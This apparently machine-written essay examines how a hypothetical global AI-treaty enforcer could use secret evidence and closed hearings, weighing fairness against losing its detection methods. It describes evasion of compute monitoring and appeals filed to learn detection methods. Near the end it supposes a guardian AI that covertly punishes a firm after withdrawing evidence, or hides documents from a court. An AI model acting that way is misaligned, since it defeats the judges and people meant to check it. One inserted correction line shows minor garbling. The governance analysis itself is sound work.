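# Secret evidence and closed hearings when a global AI enforcer must hide how it detects violations

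## The right to know the case and the enforcer's need for secrecy

Secret evidence is evidence that a court or other decision-maker uses against someone without letting that person see it. Governments rely on it in cases about deportation, terrorism and financial sanctions, where showing the evidence could expose an informant or a wiretap. The practice conflicts with one of the oldest rules of fair procedure, that the accused may hear the accusation and answer it.

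A body that enforced limits on AI worldwide would face the same conflict. Much of what it would look for, such as computer chips in an unmarked building or the software running on them, becomes easy to hide once violators know how the body searches. "The enforcer" here means the body or AI system that detects breaches of a global rule on AI and imposes measures in response. "The appellant" means the state, firm or person who challenges a measure.

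Suppose an enforcer orders a firm to shut its data centre, alleging that in March the firm secretly trained an AI model there using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, the most that a treaty allows. The firm denies it and asks what the allegation is based on, but the enforcer will not say. The firm and the treaty are invented, but the limit is one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes, above which training would be illegal.

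An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 such operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, the firm would need only a thousand chips and 29 days to reach the limit it is accused of breaking. That many chips would fit in one hall of a data centre.

The enforcer may have a good reason to keep its detection method secret (the sensor, source, software or threshold by which it found the alleged breach). Suppose it found the run by watching how much electricity the site drew. If it admits this at a hearing, the next firm can buy batteries or spread the work over ten buildings, and the method will catch fewer violations.

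### What a global enforcer could be

No enforcer with worldwide powers over AI exists as of December 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he spoke to the Security Council about two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither body is responsible for detecting violations.

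The modest version of an enforcer is a treaty agency with a human director and inspectors, which uses AI to sift chip sales, power readings, satellite images and whistleblower tips. A person signs any order to close a data centre, and a court can question that person.

A guardian AI is a much more radical idea. It would be more capable than any human institution, and would itself watch the world and stop dangerous acts. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called his version the Sysop and described it as "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". He argued that if many independent superintelligences each ran their own territory, one of them would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. And if defence were stronger than attack, nobody could rescue people whose rulers tortured them. He argued that a single system underneath all the others would prevent both outcomes.

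Yudkowsky did not think such a system had to be intrusive. In a footnote, he imagined a man who can do anything with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, when he gets an "illegal operation" error. He conceded that this picture was very anthropomorphic. Such an error message gives no reasons for the refusal, which matters much more to someone wrongly stopped while building a telescope than to someone who was building the laser.

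Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more limited and temporary. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Two of its goals look a little like legal safeguards. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. I doubt either would help the data-centre firm much.

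[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and should read: "Neither goal would help the data-centre firm much."]

A majority would presumably want a hidden training run stopped, but the firm says there was no run, and a Nanny AI could understand its own goals perfectly and still get that fact wrong. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also objected that making such a system safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, nobody should assume that a guardian built early as a stopgap would make no mistakes.

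### Why courts show a party the evidence

A US government order has already led a company to shut down AI models worldwide, and the episode shows how an accused firm uses whatever evidence it can get. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

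Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The government's side disagrees about how the company behaved. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls told reporters that Anthropic had brushed off early warnings, while a source close to the company replied that officials had presented no details.

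The simplest reason to show a party the evidence is that the party can spot errors nobody else can. Suppose the enforcer inferred from electricity readings that 1,000 chips in the data centre trained a model for 30 days. That comes to 1.04 × 10^24 operations, four per cent over the limit. But the firm's maintenance log shows that half the chips were off for ten of those days, while the electricity went into testing a new cooling plant. The total falls to about 8.6 × 10^23, which is legal. Or the chips may have trained nothing and spent the month answering customers' questions with an existing model. An able analyst at the enforcer could miss either explanation, because the log is at the firm's office. A guardian AI with Goertzel's surveillance powers might hold a copy, but the firm would still have the strongest motive to search it.

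Anthropic used its partial view of the evidence in this way. After seeing a demonstration of the technique, the company answered that the software flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it could make the claim only because it had seen the demonstration, and a court could then have tested that claim.

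American judges call this danger the risk of erroneous deprivation. In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), a federal court ruled for Anthropic on its due process claim after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The court found a serious risk of error and no urgency that justified applying the label without due process first. The data-centre enforcer might well be able to show urgency, because a forbidden run on 10,000 chips takes under three days. That is a good reason to close the site before holding a hearing, but it does not explain why the firm should go into that hearing without knowing the case against it.

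Another reason to disclose the case is respect for the person judged. Punishing someone without telling her why treats her like a faulty machine. This matters even when the enforcer punishes a firm, because engineers lose their jobs when a data centre closes, and a director may face penalties in his own name. As a guardian AI gets better at finding violators, appellants have fewer mistakes to catch, but its duty to explain itself to the people it punishes does not shrink in the same way.

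Disclosure also restrains the accuser, because officials who expect a hostile reader check their evidence before acting on it. Rasser recounts that the June order followed a report by Amazon security researchers, which Amazon's chief executive passed to the Treasury Secretary, and that it remains unclear whether any third party validated the claims. He warns of a system in which "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". A global enforcer would receive many of its tips from states or firms that are rivals of the accused, and some of those tips would be wrong or malicious. A guardian AI would not fear embarrassment, so any restraint would have to come from people with the power to correct it, who would also need to see the evidence.

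People who regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival can accept all of this and still side with the enforcer. They argue that a wrongly closed data centre can reopen, while the consequences of missing one training run could be irreversible. How widely that argument applies depends on what the enforcer wants to hide.

### Four things an enforcer may hide

The enforcer may hide the allegation itself. If an order mentions only "global safety", the firm cannot tell whether it is accused of training too large a model, buying undeclared chips or doing banned research. It cannot deny a specific charge, and if it broke a rule by accident, it does not know what to fix. Anthropic was partly in this position in June, when it had to infer the government's concern before it could reply.

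If the firm knows the allegation but not the supporting facts, it can deny the training run, but a guilty firm would deny it too. It loses the chance to offer an alibi because, without dates, a number of chips or an estimate of total compute, it does not know which records to bring. It could hand over every log for three years, but that would expose trade secrets and customers' data, and might still not address the reading that worried the enforcer.

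Hiding the source or method does a different kind of harm, and sometimes none. A firm that knows the alleged dates can produce its maintenance log and may win without learning who or what led the enforcer to those dates. The source matters if the enforcer replies that the log is forged. The court must then choose between two records, and the firm cannot challenge the reliability of the enforcer's evidence without knowing where it came from. If it knew, it might be able to show that the informant was an engineer it had dismissed, or that the power sensor reads high in cold weather.

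The threshold for action is different from the legal limit. The limit of 10^24 operations is public, as it must be for firms to comply with it deliberately. But the enforcer also needs a rule for when to step in, based on how large its estimate is and how confident it is in that estimate. If its estimates can be wrong by 20 per cent, a reading four per cent over the limit is weak grounds for closing a data centre. A firm that does not know the threshold for action cannot make that argument, or complain that the enforcer left other firms with the same readings alone. Anthropic argued about such a threshold in June, objecting that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

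These secrets cannot always be fully separated. If only three engineers knew the minute a run began, disclosing it as a supporting fact nearly identifies the informant.

Courts that hear secret evidence distinguish open material, which the appellant may see, from closed material, which only the court, the enforcer and cleared lawyers may see. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the appellant's interests in the closed hearing but does not take instructions from the appellant. A gist is a summary of closed material that can be given to the appellant. For the data-centre firm, the gist might be that between 2 and 31 March about 1,000 chips at the site ran a single training job. The firm could check that against its maintenance log without learning whether the enforcer had relied on an electricity meter or on one of the firm's own engineers.

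## What the enforcer loses when a detection method is disclosed

If the data-centre firm learns at its appeal that the enforcer watched its electricity use, the case against it stays as strong as before, because the readings already exist. The damage comes later, when other firms decide whether an illegal training run is now worth the risk, given their chance of getting away with it and the penalty if they fail.

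### How many disclosures deterrence can survive

An illegal run is worth g to a firm if the enforcer misses it and costs the firm L if the enforcer catches it. If the probability of detection is p, the run earns the firm (1 − p)g − pL on average. The firm gains nothing by cheating when that amount is zero or less, which happens when p is at least g/(g + L).

Suppose g is $10 million and L is $90 million. The threshold is 10/100, so the enforcer needs to catch only one violator in ten. If it catches four in ten (p = 0.4), cheating loses a firm $30 million on average. Now suppose each appeal reveals something about the method and cuts p by a tenth of its previous value. The first appeal brings p to 0.36 and the second to 0.324. After thirteen, p is 0.102, still just above the threshold. The fourteenth brings it to 0.092, and cheating becomes profitable on average.

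A worldwide enforcer could use up all fourteen within a year. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that finding hidden AI chips in the United States alone would, in many scenarios, take about 30,000 physical inspections a year. If one inspection in a thousand led to an appeal that disclosed something new, the fourteenth disclosure would come in the sixth month.

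How much a disclosure harms the enforcer depends heavily on how far its chance of detecting a violation starts above the level needed to deter cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In the main example, a country gains 0.7 units by breaking the agreement unnoticed and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, so deterrence requires a detection chance of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The countries pay for the monitoring themselves and prefer to buy no more than they need, so a disclosure that cut detection by a tenth would make cheating worthwhile. They could afford a margin above that level at the start of the pause, but it would shrink to nothing by month 19, because growing computing power lets a cheat catch up faster and gives its rival less time to notice.

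Deterrence is also a low standard, because at Gan's threshold 68 per cent of secret attempts would still succeed. People who think one illegal run could kill everyone will want to catch nearly every attempt, and for them every disclosure is a loss, even if p stays above the threshold. Violators also differ in how much they stand to gain. If a government values a secret run at $90 million instead of $10 million, the threshold rises to one half, and an enforcer with p = 0.4 would not have deterred it even before the disclosure.

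Using several methods reduces the loss, provided that they work independently. If three methods each catch 16 per cent of violators, a violator escapes all three 59 per cent of the time (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84), so together they catch about 41 per cent. If a court publishes one method and it stops working completely, the other two still catch 29 per cent. If another fails, the last one catches 16 per cent, which is enough to deter the firm with $10 million to gain. An enforcer that relied on a single method to catch 40 per cent would catch no one after such a disclosure.

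*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each method covers the gaps in the others, but real methods share some of their gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed the methods in eight proposals for controlling AI and found that satellite images and electricity records both become less useful as facilities get smaller. A small site may escape both for the same reason, so the true combined chance of detection will be lower than the multiplication suggests.

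### Which methods depend on secrecy

Several papers list ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. Wasil and colleagues describe ten and group them by the cooperation they need from the suspected state or from chip makers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned AI research. None of these papers ranks the methods by how much they depend on secrecy, but their descriptions support a rough ranking, with the most dependent at the top.

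| Method | What must stay secret | Likely damage from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Spies, informants and intercepted messages | Who the source is, or how the agency gets the messages | Usually ends the source, and may endanger a person |
| Hidden sensors | Where they are | Violators can avoid them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Who made the report | Little, if the name stays secret |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Little, apart from the threshold for action | Some, mostly for small sites |
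| Surprise inspections | The date, until inspectors arrive | None after the visit |
| Chips that report their location or use | Cryptographic keys | Little, if the design is sound |
| Declared inspections and cameras | Nothing | Little or none |

Methods near the bottom keep working because knowing about an inspection does not help a firm much if it cannot keep the inspectors out. Physical measurements can be just as robust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish Russia's banned SS-20 missiles from its permitted SS-25s, which looked identical from the outside. Trained experts could validate the measurement for themselves.

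Only some of the open methods are ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, with the strongest precedent of any method, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Chips that report on themselves could monitor continuously, but Baker and colleagues warned that violators could probably get round chip-based checks until research had advanced much further. Human sources are easier to set up, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin in less than a year.

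What the enforcer loses also depends heavily on whether it already knows about the site. Of the mechanisms in Scher's list, 17 apply to organisations or chips that their owners have declared, and most of these can be used openly. Another eight, including intelligence gathering, sting operations and whistleblowers, are for finding covert projects. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They estimate that satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 chips or more, but detection gets much harder below that number. A hidden site with a thousand chips, as many as the data-centre firm has, would be well below it.

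The firm's limit of 10^24 operations comes from a draft treaty that relies mainly on member states' own intelligence to find such places, though Scher and colleagues add whistleblowers and challenge inspections. An enforcer under that treaty would often have little other evidence to show a court in the cases where it most needed secrecy.

Parshall's method of finding hidden sites is an exception because it is already public. The electricity that enters a branch of the grid must equal what the meters on that branch record, apart from small losses, so a gap between the two points to an undeclared load. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as 20 American homes. The Canadian utility BC Hydro made similar comparisons to find illegal cannabis farms, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent. Some hidden chips would not stand out in the records, so inspectors would have to look for those.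 Refusing to admit that it had read a firm's electricity meter would not help an enforcer keep the method secret, but it might still have good reason to hide which sites it was watching.

### How appeals leak

Several gists may together reveal a detection method even if each is safe by itself. Suppose violators can think of eight methods the enforcer might be using, and each gist contains a detail, such as the hour a run began or an exact number of chips, that only half of the remaining methods could have produced. Three gists would narrow the eight methods to four, then two, then one, though no judge would have objected to any of the three individually. Real gists will not divide the possibilities so evenly, and an enforcer that uses several methods will confuse anyone who tries this.

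American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for an agency, because almost any fact might reveal something when combined with others. A court can test the argument only if it knows what earlier appellants learned. With appeals in many countries, someone would have to keep a central record of every gist, and that record would itself be worth stealing.

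Some appellants may file to learn how the enforcer detected them. If a company has two secret sites and the enforcer has found one, an appeal can be worth the lawyers' fees even if the company expects to lose, because anything it learns about the detection method may help it hide the other site. A state could pay for its companies' appeals for the same reason.

American criminal courts already deal with a related tactic called graymail, in which the defence demands sensitive information in the hope that the prosecution will drop the charges to protect it. *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler 2025) discusses how courts resist this by making defendants show that the information is material to their defence. The data-centre firm could pass that test for dates and chip numbers, which it needs to find the right maintenance log, but would struggle to justify a request for a list of every sensor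 in the country. Wexler notes that courts may go further and require defendants to show that the information is necessary, which is hard to do when they have never seen it.

Leaks can do more damage when the method is a computer program, because anyone with a copy can keep trying changes until the program no longer detects the violation. *The Algorithm Game* (2018), by the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, describes how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, its operators revise it, and people adapt again. If enforcement follows this pattern, the loss from a disclosure depends on how quickly the enforcer can revise its method.

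Sometimes a disclosed method stops working almost immediately. The FBI once had a hacking tool that identified visitors to websites carrying child sexual abuse material. After the tool leaked to Reddit, a software patch made it useless in less than twelve hours. That single disclosure reduced p for that method to zero, so the steady loss of a tenth in the earlier calculation is only an illustration. A guardian AI might be able to replace a leaked method within minutes, in which case p would recover between appeals. But if it ran the same program everywhere, a leak from one courtroom would weaken it worldwide until it replaced the method.

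### Reasons to disclose more

Cryptographers have long distrusted systems that work only while their design is secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which the army can easily change, has to be secret. Engineers now apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to many kinds of security systems.

Surprise inspections fit the principle well. If an enforcer can visit four of ten declared data centres each month and draws the four by lot, a firm may know exactly how the inspections work and still face a 40 per cent chance of a visit to any given centre. The result of the draw serves as the key. Because the enforcer makes a new draw every month, each result needs to stay secret for only a few weeks, and a court can later publish the old results without harm.

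Mathematicians have studied such situations since Melvin Dresher's work on inspection games, in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) includes a version in which the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance. The other side then does best by obeying the law as long as any inspections remain. The inspector gains by announcing the odds of inspection while keeping the dates secret.

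An agency cannot replace an exposed informant the way an army replaces a compromised key. Baker and colleagues also point out that openness may help violators deceive a system if its designers have not had time to make it airtight. They suggest letting outsiders vet some details and keeping others confidential, so that "both known and unknown mechanisms can deter violations".

Secret methods also have a weakness as deterrents, because firms act on the probability of detection they believe in, which may be far from the true one. If the enforcer catches four violators in ten but firms think it catches one in twenty, firms that would gain $10 million if undetected and lose $90 million if caught will cheat, and six in ten will get away with it. Telling firms about the method could prevent those violations, as long as it still caught at least one violator in ten afterwards.

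The evidence from ordinary crime is limited. Police have used fingerprints openly for over a century, and many burglars still don't wear gloves, but Wexler observes that nobody knows how many more would leave prints if the technique were secret. She also cites the economist Jennifer Doleac, who found in 2017 that adding offenders to a DNA database deterred them from further crimes. That finding supports openness about a method that is hard to avoid, but it is little help in judging whether to disclose a hidden sensor that a firm could keep away from.

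Agencies also exaggerate their need for secrecy. The Stingray tricks nearby mobile phones into giving up information that lets police track them. For more than a decade, police across the United States relied on Stingray evidence in court while concealing the device. According to *Law Enforcement Privilege*, they routinely used it without a warrant, gave judges misleading applications and lied about it at hearings. Sales contracts required them to withhold how it worked even if a court ordered disclosure, and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases to protect it.

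A defendant who represented himself exposed the device after spending years in prison researching the police who had arrested him. Once judges could examine the device, several courts ruled that police need a warrant to use it, and in 2015 the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security began to require warrants too. The secrecy had shielded searches that courts later found unconstitutional.

The police were partly right that disclosure would weaken the Stingray. Apple and Google have since added optional settings that stop phones from connecting to such devices, which presumably helps some criminals. Disclosure lowered p, though nobody has measured by how much. But the method that police had called too sensitive to discuss still had some value after it was disclosed. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the Secret Service and the immigration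 enforcement agency were still using it, and were still breaking the rules on its use.

### Wexler's test for secrecy claims

The law enforcement privilege helped protect the Stingray from disclosure. It lets American prosecutors use the results of a secret method as evidence without revealing how the method works. More than 1,100 federal court opinions have mentioned it in about forty years. Wexler objects that courts accept a privilege claim whenever disclosure might make a method less effective, which is true of almost any method. Courts have even declined to rule out secrecy for the type of battery in a recording device.

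She argues that judges should ask how much the risk of a leak would rise if the method were disclosed in court. The public would not see the method, but the defence's lawyers or experts would, under a protective order that forbids them to pass it on. They could go to prison if they broke the order.

To judge the added risk, the court would look at how the agency guarded the method before the dispute began, including who had access, whether they signed nondisclosure agreements and whether they had to return the material afterwards. The court would normally order disclosure if the agency had been careless, or if a protective order could be at least as strict as the agency's own precautions. It could decide this at a public hearing with both sides present, because the rules for handling a secret do not reveal it. The agency would also find it harder to fake years of past conduct than to exaggerate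 the risk when testifying.

In *United States v. Budziak*, prosecutors said that the FBI had created the software it used to investigate the defendant's computer, that only law enforcement used it, and that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. When the court ordered disclosure, the FBI admitted that it did not have the source code. A private contractor had written it, the contractor's employees had dispersed, and the FBI did not know whether any of them had kept copies. The court dismissed the charges.

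In *United States v. Pirosko*, by contrast, two courts let the prosecution withhold a similar program. The program's developer advertises having trained more than 10,000 officers in 102 countries. A protective order for one defence expert would have been at least as strict as any agreement those officers had signed.

Wexler's test measures how much risk of a leak the agency was already willing to accept, as a rough calculation shows. If each person who knows a method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak is 18.1 per cent a year when 200 people know it and 0.5 per cent when only five do. Telling two defence experts raises those figures to 18.3 and 0.7 per cent. The added risk is roughly the same in both cases, so wide circulation does not make a method safer to show to two more people. But an agency that accepted an 18 per cent risk can hardly object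 to another fifth of a percentage point, while one that trusted only five people has a much better argument against disclosure.

Wexler considers the objection that an agency may have been careless with a method that really is sensitive, and that the public would then suffer for the agency's mistake. She replies that disclosure under a protective order creates only a risk of harm, that the threat of disclosure will lead agencies to take more care, and that judges could still depart from the default. Her reply is persuasive for an ordinary police force, but less so for an enforcer whose best method guards against a catastrophic training run. A judge in that case would probably depart from the default.

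Agencies might respond in the opposite way and keep every method secret, sensitive or not. Wexler answers that a careful agency should not win automatically. She also argues that secrecy limits how many officers can use a method and makes it harder to work with other forces, so agencies will not bother to hide methods that do not need it. She concedes that this fails with officers who are hiding fraud, since they will put up with almost any inconvenience. It would also fail with a guardian AI. An AI that does all its own detection has no colleagues to inform and loses nothing by keeping every method to itself, so a court could not infer from its secrecy which methods are sensitive.

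Another objection is that judges like deferring to the police, because it saves time and avoids difficult rulings. Wexler accepts that many do, but thinks that even one judge who took up the test could do a lot of good. Critics may also worry that after the hearing a protective order could keep evidence of police misconduct from the public, or that a newspaper could persuade a court to lift the order once the evidence has come up at trial. Wexler would leave such questions to a later decision, but an enforcer deciding whether to show someone a method has to count the chance of later publication as part of the risk.

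Her test also depends on threats that an international court might not be able to make. An American judge can jail an expert who leaks, but a tribunal hearing a state's appeal may have no such power over that state's lawyers, and the state may reward them for passing on what they learn. Each new appeal would also let more people learn the method. With two new experts in each of fourteen appeals, the number of people who know it would grow from five to 33, and the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 0.5 per cent to more than 3 per cent. If the same two cleared lawyers acted in all fourteen, it would rise only to 0.7 per cent.

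## How a closed hearing works

British judges have rejected using an arrangement like Wexler's protective order for national security evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the former judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, says a lawyer who saw the secret could not discuss it with her client, might accidentally reveal it, and would need a security clearance that some of her colleagues might not get. Instead, the firm and its lawyers leave the room, and a special advocate argues on the firm's behalf. *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* (Tomkins, 2014) called Britain "a net exporter" of national security law, so other countries may well copy this procedure.

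### Four ways to deal with secret evidence

Suppose the enforcer's proof is a month of readings from a sensor hidden on the site's power line. If the judge ordered the enforcer to show the readings to the firm, the firm could answer them properly, but the enforcer would find it harder to detect later violations.

The judge could also exclude the readings under public interest immunity, a rule that removes secret material from a case, so that neither side may rely on it and the judge must ignore it when deciding the case. An authority claims immunity when disclosing relevant evidence would carry a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest. It must first weigh that harm against the harm that secrecy would do to justice. The judge then reads the material in private and makes the final decision on whether to exclude it.

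Judges once had no such power. In 1942 the families of 99 men who had died when a submarine sank during tests were suing its manufacturers, and the Admiralty refused to release the plans. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that no judge could question a minister's certificate. It abandoned that rule for England in 1968, but the change made little difference in national security cases. When Parliament debated closed hearings in 2012 and 2013, even people who preferred public interest immunity said the weighing had never led to the release of national security material.

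Excluding the evidence hurts whichever side needed it. If the readings are the enforcer's only proof, the enforcer loses the case, and a firm that did train an illegal model can reopen its site. But if the enforcer also has an informant who will testify openly, and the readings contradict him, excluding the readings deprives the firm of its best defence.

The enforcer can protect the sensor by withdrawing the allegation, or the whole case. It then bears the consequences, as does anyone the illegal model might harm. If the firm is suing for damages, an enforcer that gives up must pay them, perhaps for something it did not do.

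In a closed hearing, the judge can rely on the readings while the firm waits outside. This lets the enforcer use its evidence without revealing how it detects violations, but the firm may lose because of readings that it could have explained.

### From Chahal to Al Rawi

Britain adopted closed hearings after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The government wanted to deport a man named Chahal to India on national security grounds, and he could not appeal to a court. He could put his case to an advisory panel, but without a lawyer. The Home Secretary decided how much to tell him and could ignore the panel's advice, which stayed confidential. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that this procedure breached his rights to an effective remedy and to have a court review his detention.

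Amnesty International, Liberty and other human rights groups had told the European court that Canada used special advocates in such cases. The court described the Canadian system in a single paragraph and called it a more effective form of control. Tomkins cites the legal scholar David Jenkins, who argues that the court understood the system only superficially and overlooked its persistent problems with fairness. Parliament responded to the ruling in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears national security appeals about deportation, immigration and loss of citizenship, partly in closed session. By 2010, British law allowed special advocates in 21 kinds of proceedings.

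Ordinary claims for damages were not among them. In *Al Rawi v Security Service*, six men who had been held at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere sued the British intelligence services and three government departments for contributing to their detention and mistreatment. The government said it had 250,000 relevant documents and might have to claim immunity for 140,000 of them, which would take at least three years, so it asked for a closed trial instead.

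The Court of Appeal refused. Lord Neuberger held that a litigant's right to see and hear all the evidence before the court was so fundamental that only Parliament could override it. The government then settled the claims for £20 million plus legal costs, but the Supreme Court still ruled on the question in 2011. Its eight judges dismissed the government's appeal but agreed on little else.

Lord Kerr argued that a judge who sees everything will not necessarily reach a fairer result, because "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

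A rough calculation shows how that could happen to the data-centre firm. Suppose the judge initially puts the chance of an illegal run at 2 per cent, and the enforcer then offers three clues, each three times as likely if the run happened as if it did not. If the clues are independent, they raise the chance to about 36 per cent. But if two came from the same sensor and repeat each other, they should count as one, and the chance is only about 16 per cent. The firm's engineers might notice the duplication within minutes, but there may be nobody in a closed courtroom who knows the site well enough to look for it.

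Lord Clarke worried about the opposite danger, that a government might be innocent but able to prove it only with secret documents. If public interest immunity excluded those documents, the government would have to settle or ask the court to throw the claim out as untriable. The Court of Appeal had thrown out a claim for that reason in *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), where a police informer sued for payment for a tip about a suspected drug trafficker. Lord Clarke thought judges should be able to hold a closed trial when the only alternative was no trial.

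Tomkins doubted that this problem was common. *Carnduff* was the only reported example he could find. He thought the decision was almost certainly wrong, because the court had not considered the main cases on immunity or explored options such as blacking out parts of documents.

The argument about untriable claims is also weaker when a firm appeals a closure order. If the judge excludes the readings, the appeal can still go ahead, and the enforcer loses for lack of proof. That is a bad result if the run was real, but it is a different injustice from the one that troubled Lord Clarke. His argument is stronger if the firm sues for damages and alleges that the enforcer faked the readings. Both sides would then need the secret records, and excluding them might well make a fair trial impossible.

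Another judge in *Al Rawi*, Lord Brown, suggested sending such claims to a body like the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and can hold a hearing without telling the complainant. The European court accepted this in 2010, because surveillance would lose much of its value if the state had to confirm it. That reasoning might suit a firm's complaint that the enforcer is secretly watching it. It is much harder to apply to a data centre that the enforcer has already closed, since the owner knows that the enforcer detected it somehow.

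### What Parliament changed in 2013

After *Al Rawi*, the government proposed to allow closed hearings in civil cases generally. It said sensitive material was central to 27 pending cases, and let David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, read the files in seven. He concluded that in a small number of claims it was better to have the option of a closed hearing "for all its inadequacies". A parliamentary committee was not persuaded, and 57 special advocates called the procedure "inherently unfair".

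The Justice and Security Act 2013 adopted a narrower version of the proposal, limited to national security material. The House of Lords had voted to allow closed hearings only if a fair decision was impossible by any other means, and only after the judge had weighed the harm to security against the harm to justice. The House of Commons removed both conditions. The Act does not cover criminal cases, so it would not let a British court use closed evidence to convict a director of the data-centre firm.

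### The procedure, step by step

The firm begins an ordinary case challenging the closure order. The enforcer then applies for a declaration allowing parties to ask to keep evidence closed. In Britain a minister usually applies, after considering whether to claim public interest immunity instead, but any party may apply, and the court can make the declaration without being asked.

Before making the declaration, the judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". A worldwide enforcer would need a different test, because it has no nation to protect. The obvious replacement is damage to its ability to detect violations, but almost any fact about its work could meet that test. Wexler makes the same complaint about the American police privilege.

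The declaration does not settle which documents will stay secret, and the judge need not have read them all. Tomkins expected judges to make declarations only when a case could not otherwise go ahead. Ouseley's review for the Ministry of Justice found 54 applications in the Act's first five years and very few refusals. Judges can refuse even an application that meets both conditions, but none had done so.

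Ouseley thought the courts had been careful. He found no case in which a judge had allowed a closed procedure for trivial evidence, and no sign that ministers had used it just to avoid embarrassment. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, told the same review that courts seemed too ready to accept the government's claims. The low refusal rate fits both accounts, since ministers might be applying only when they have a strong case. A 2013 case supports the critics. The Treasury persuaded the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, to read a secret judgment about an Iranian bank, and all the judges agreed afterwards that they had not needed to read it.

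Next, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. A global enforcer would need someone independent to make this appointment. The advocate can speak freely with the firm only until she receives the closed material.

The next stage, the dispute over disclosure, is the most important. The enforcer gives the judge and the special advocate all the relevant material, and gives the firm the parts it considers harmless to disclose. The special advocate lists the other passages she thinks the firm should see. The enforcer answers each request, and the judge decides any that remain disputed. In the data-centre case, she might ask for the dates of the alleged run, the number of chips, the power readings and the position of the sensor. The enforcer might agree to disclose the first two, offer a gist of the readings and refuse to reveal the sensor's position.

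The judge must let the government withhold material if disclosing it would damage national security, except where human rights law entitles the appellant to a minimum of information. The judge does not weigh secrecy against fairness, as a judge would in a claim for public interest immunity. The judge must also consider ordering a gist, or summary, of the withheld material.

If the judge decides that the firm should see the readings, the enforcer can either disclose them or keep them secret and stop relying on them. If it withholds readings that would have helped the firm, the judge can order it to drop a related argument or concede a point. This prevents an enforcer from hiding evidence of its own mistakes by withdrawing it. The British government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission.

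The choice puts pressure on an ordinary agency because it may lose the case if it withdraws the evidence. A guardian AI might withdraw the readings, lose, and then get the result it wanted by delaying the firm's next delivery of chips without giving a reason. A court would have to forbid the AI from using the withdrawn evidence for anything else, and would need a way to check that the AI obeyed.

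This stage also depends on a full search of the enforcer's records. An AI could review 250,000 documents far faster than the lawyers in *Al Rawi*. But if it also decided which ones were relevant, neither the judge nor the special advocate could easily tell what it had left out.

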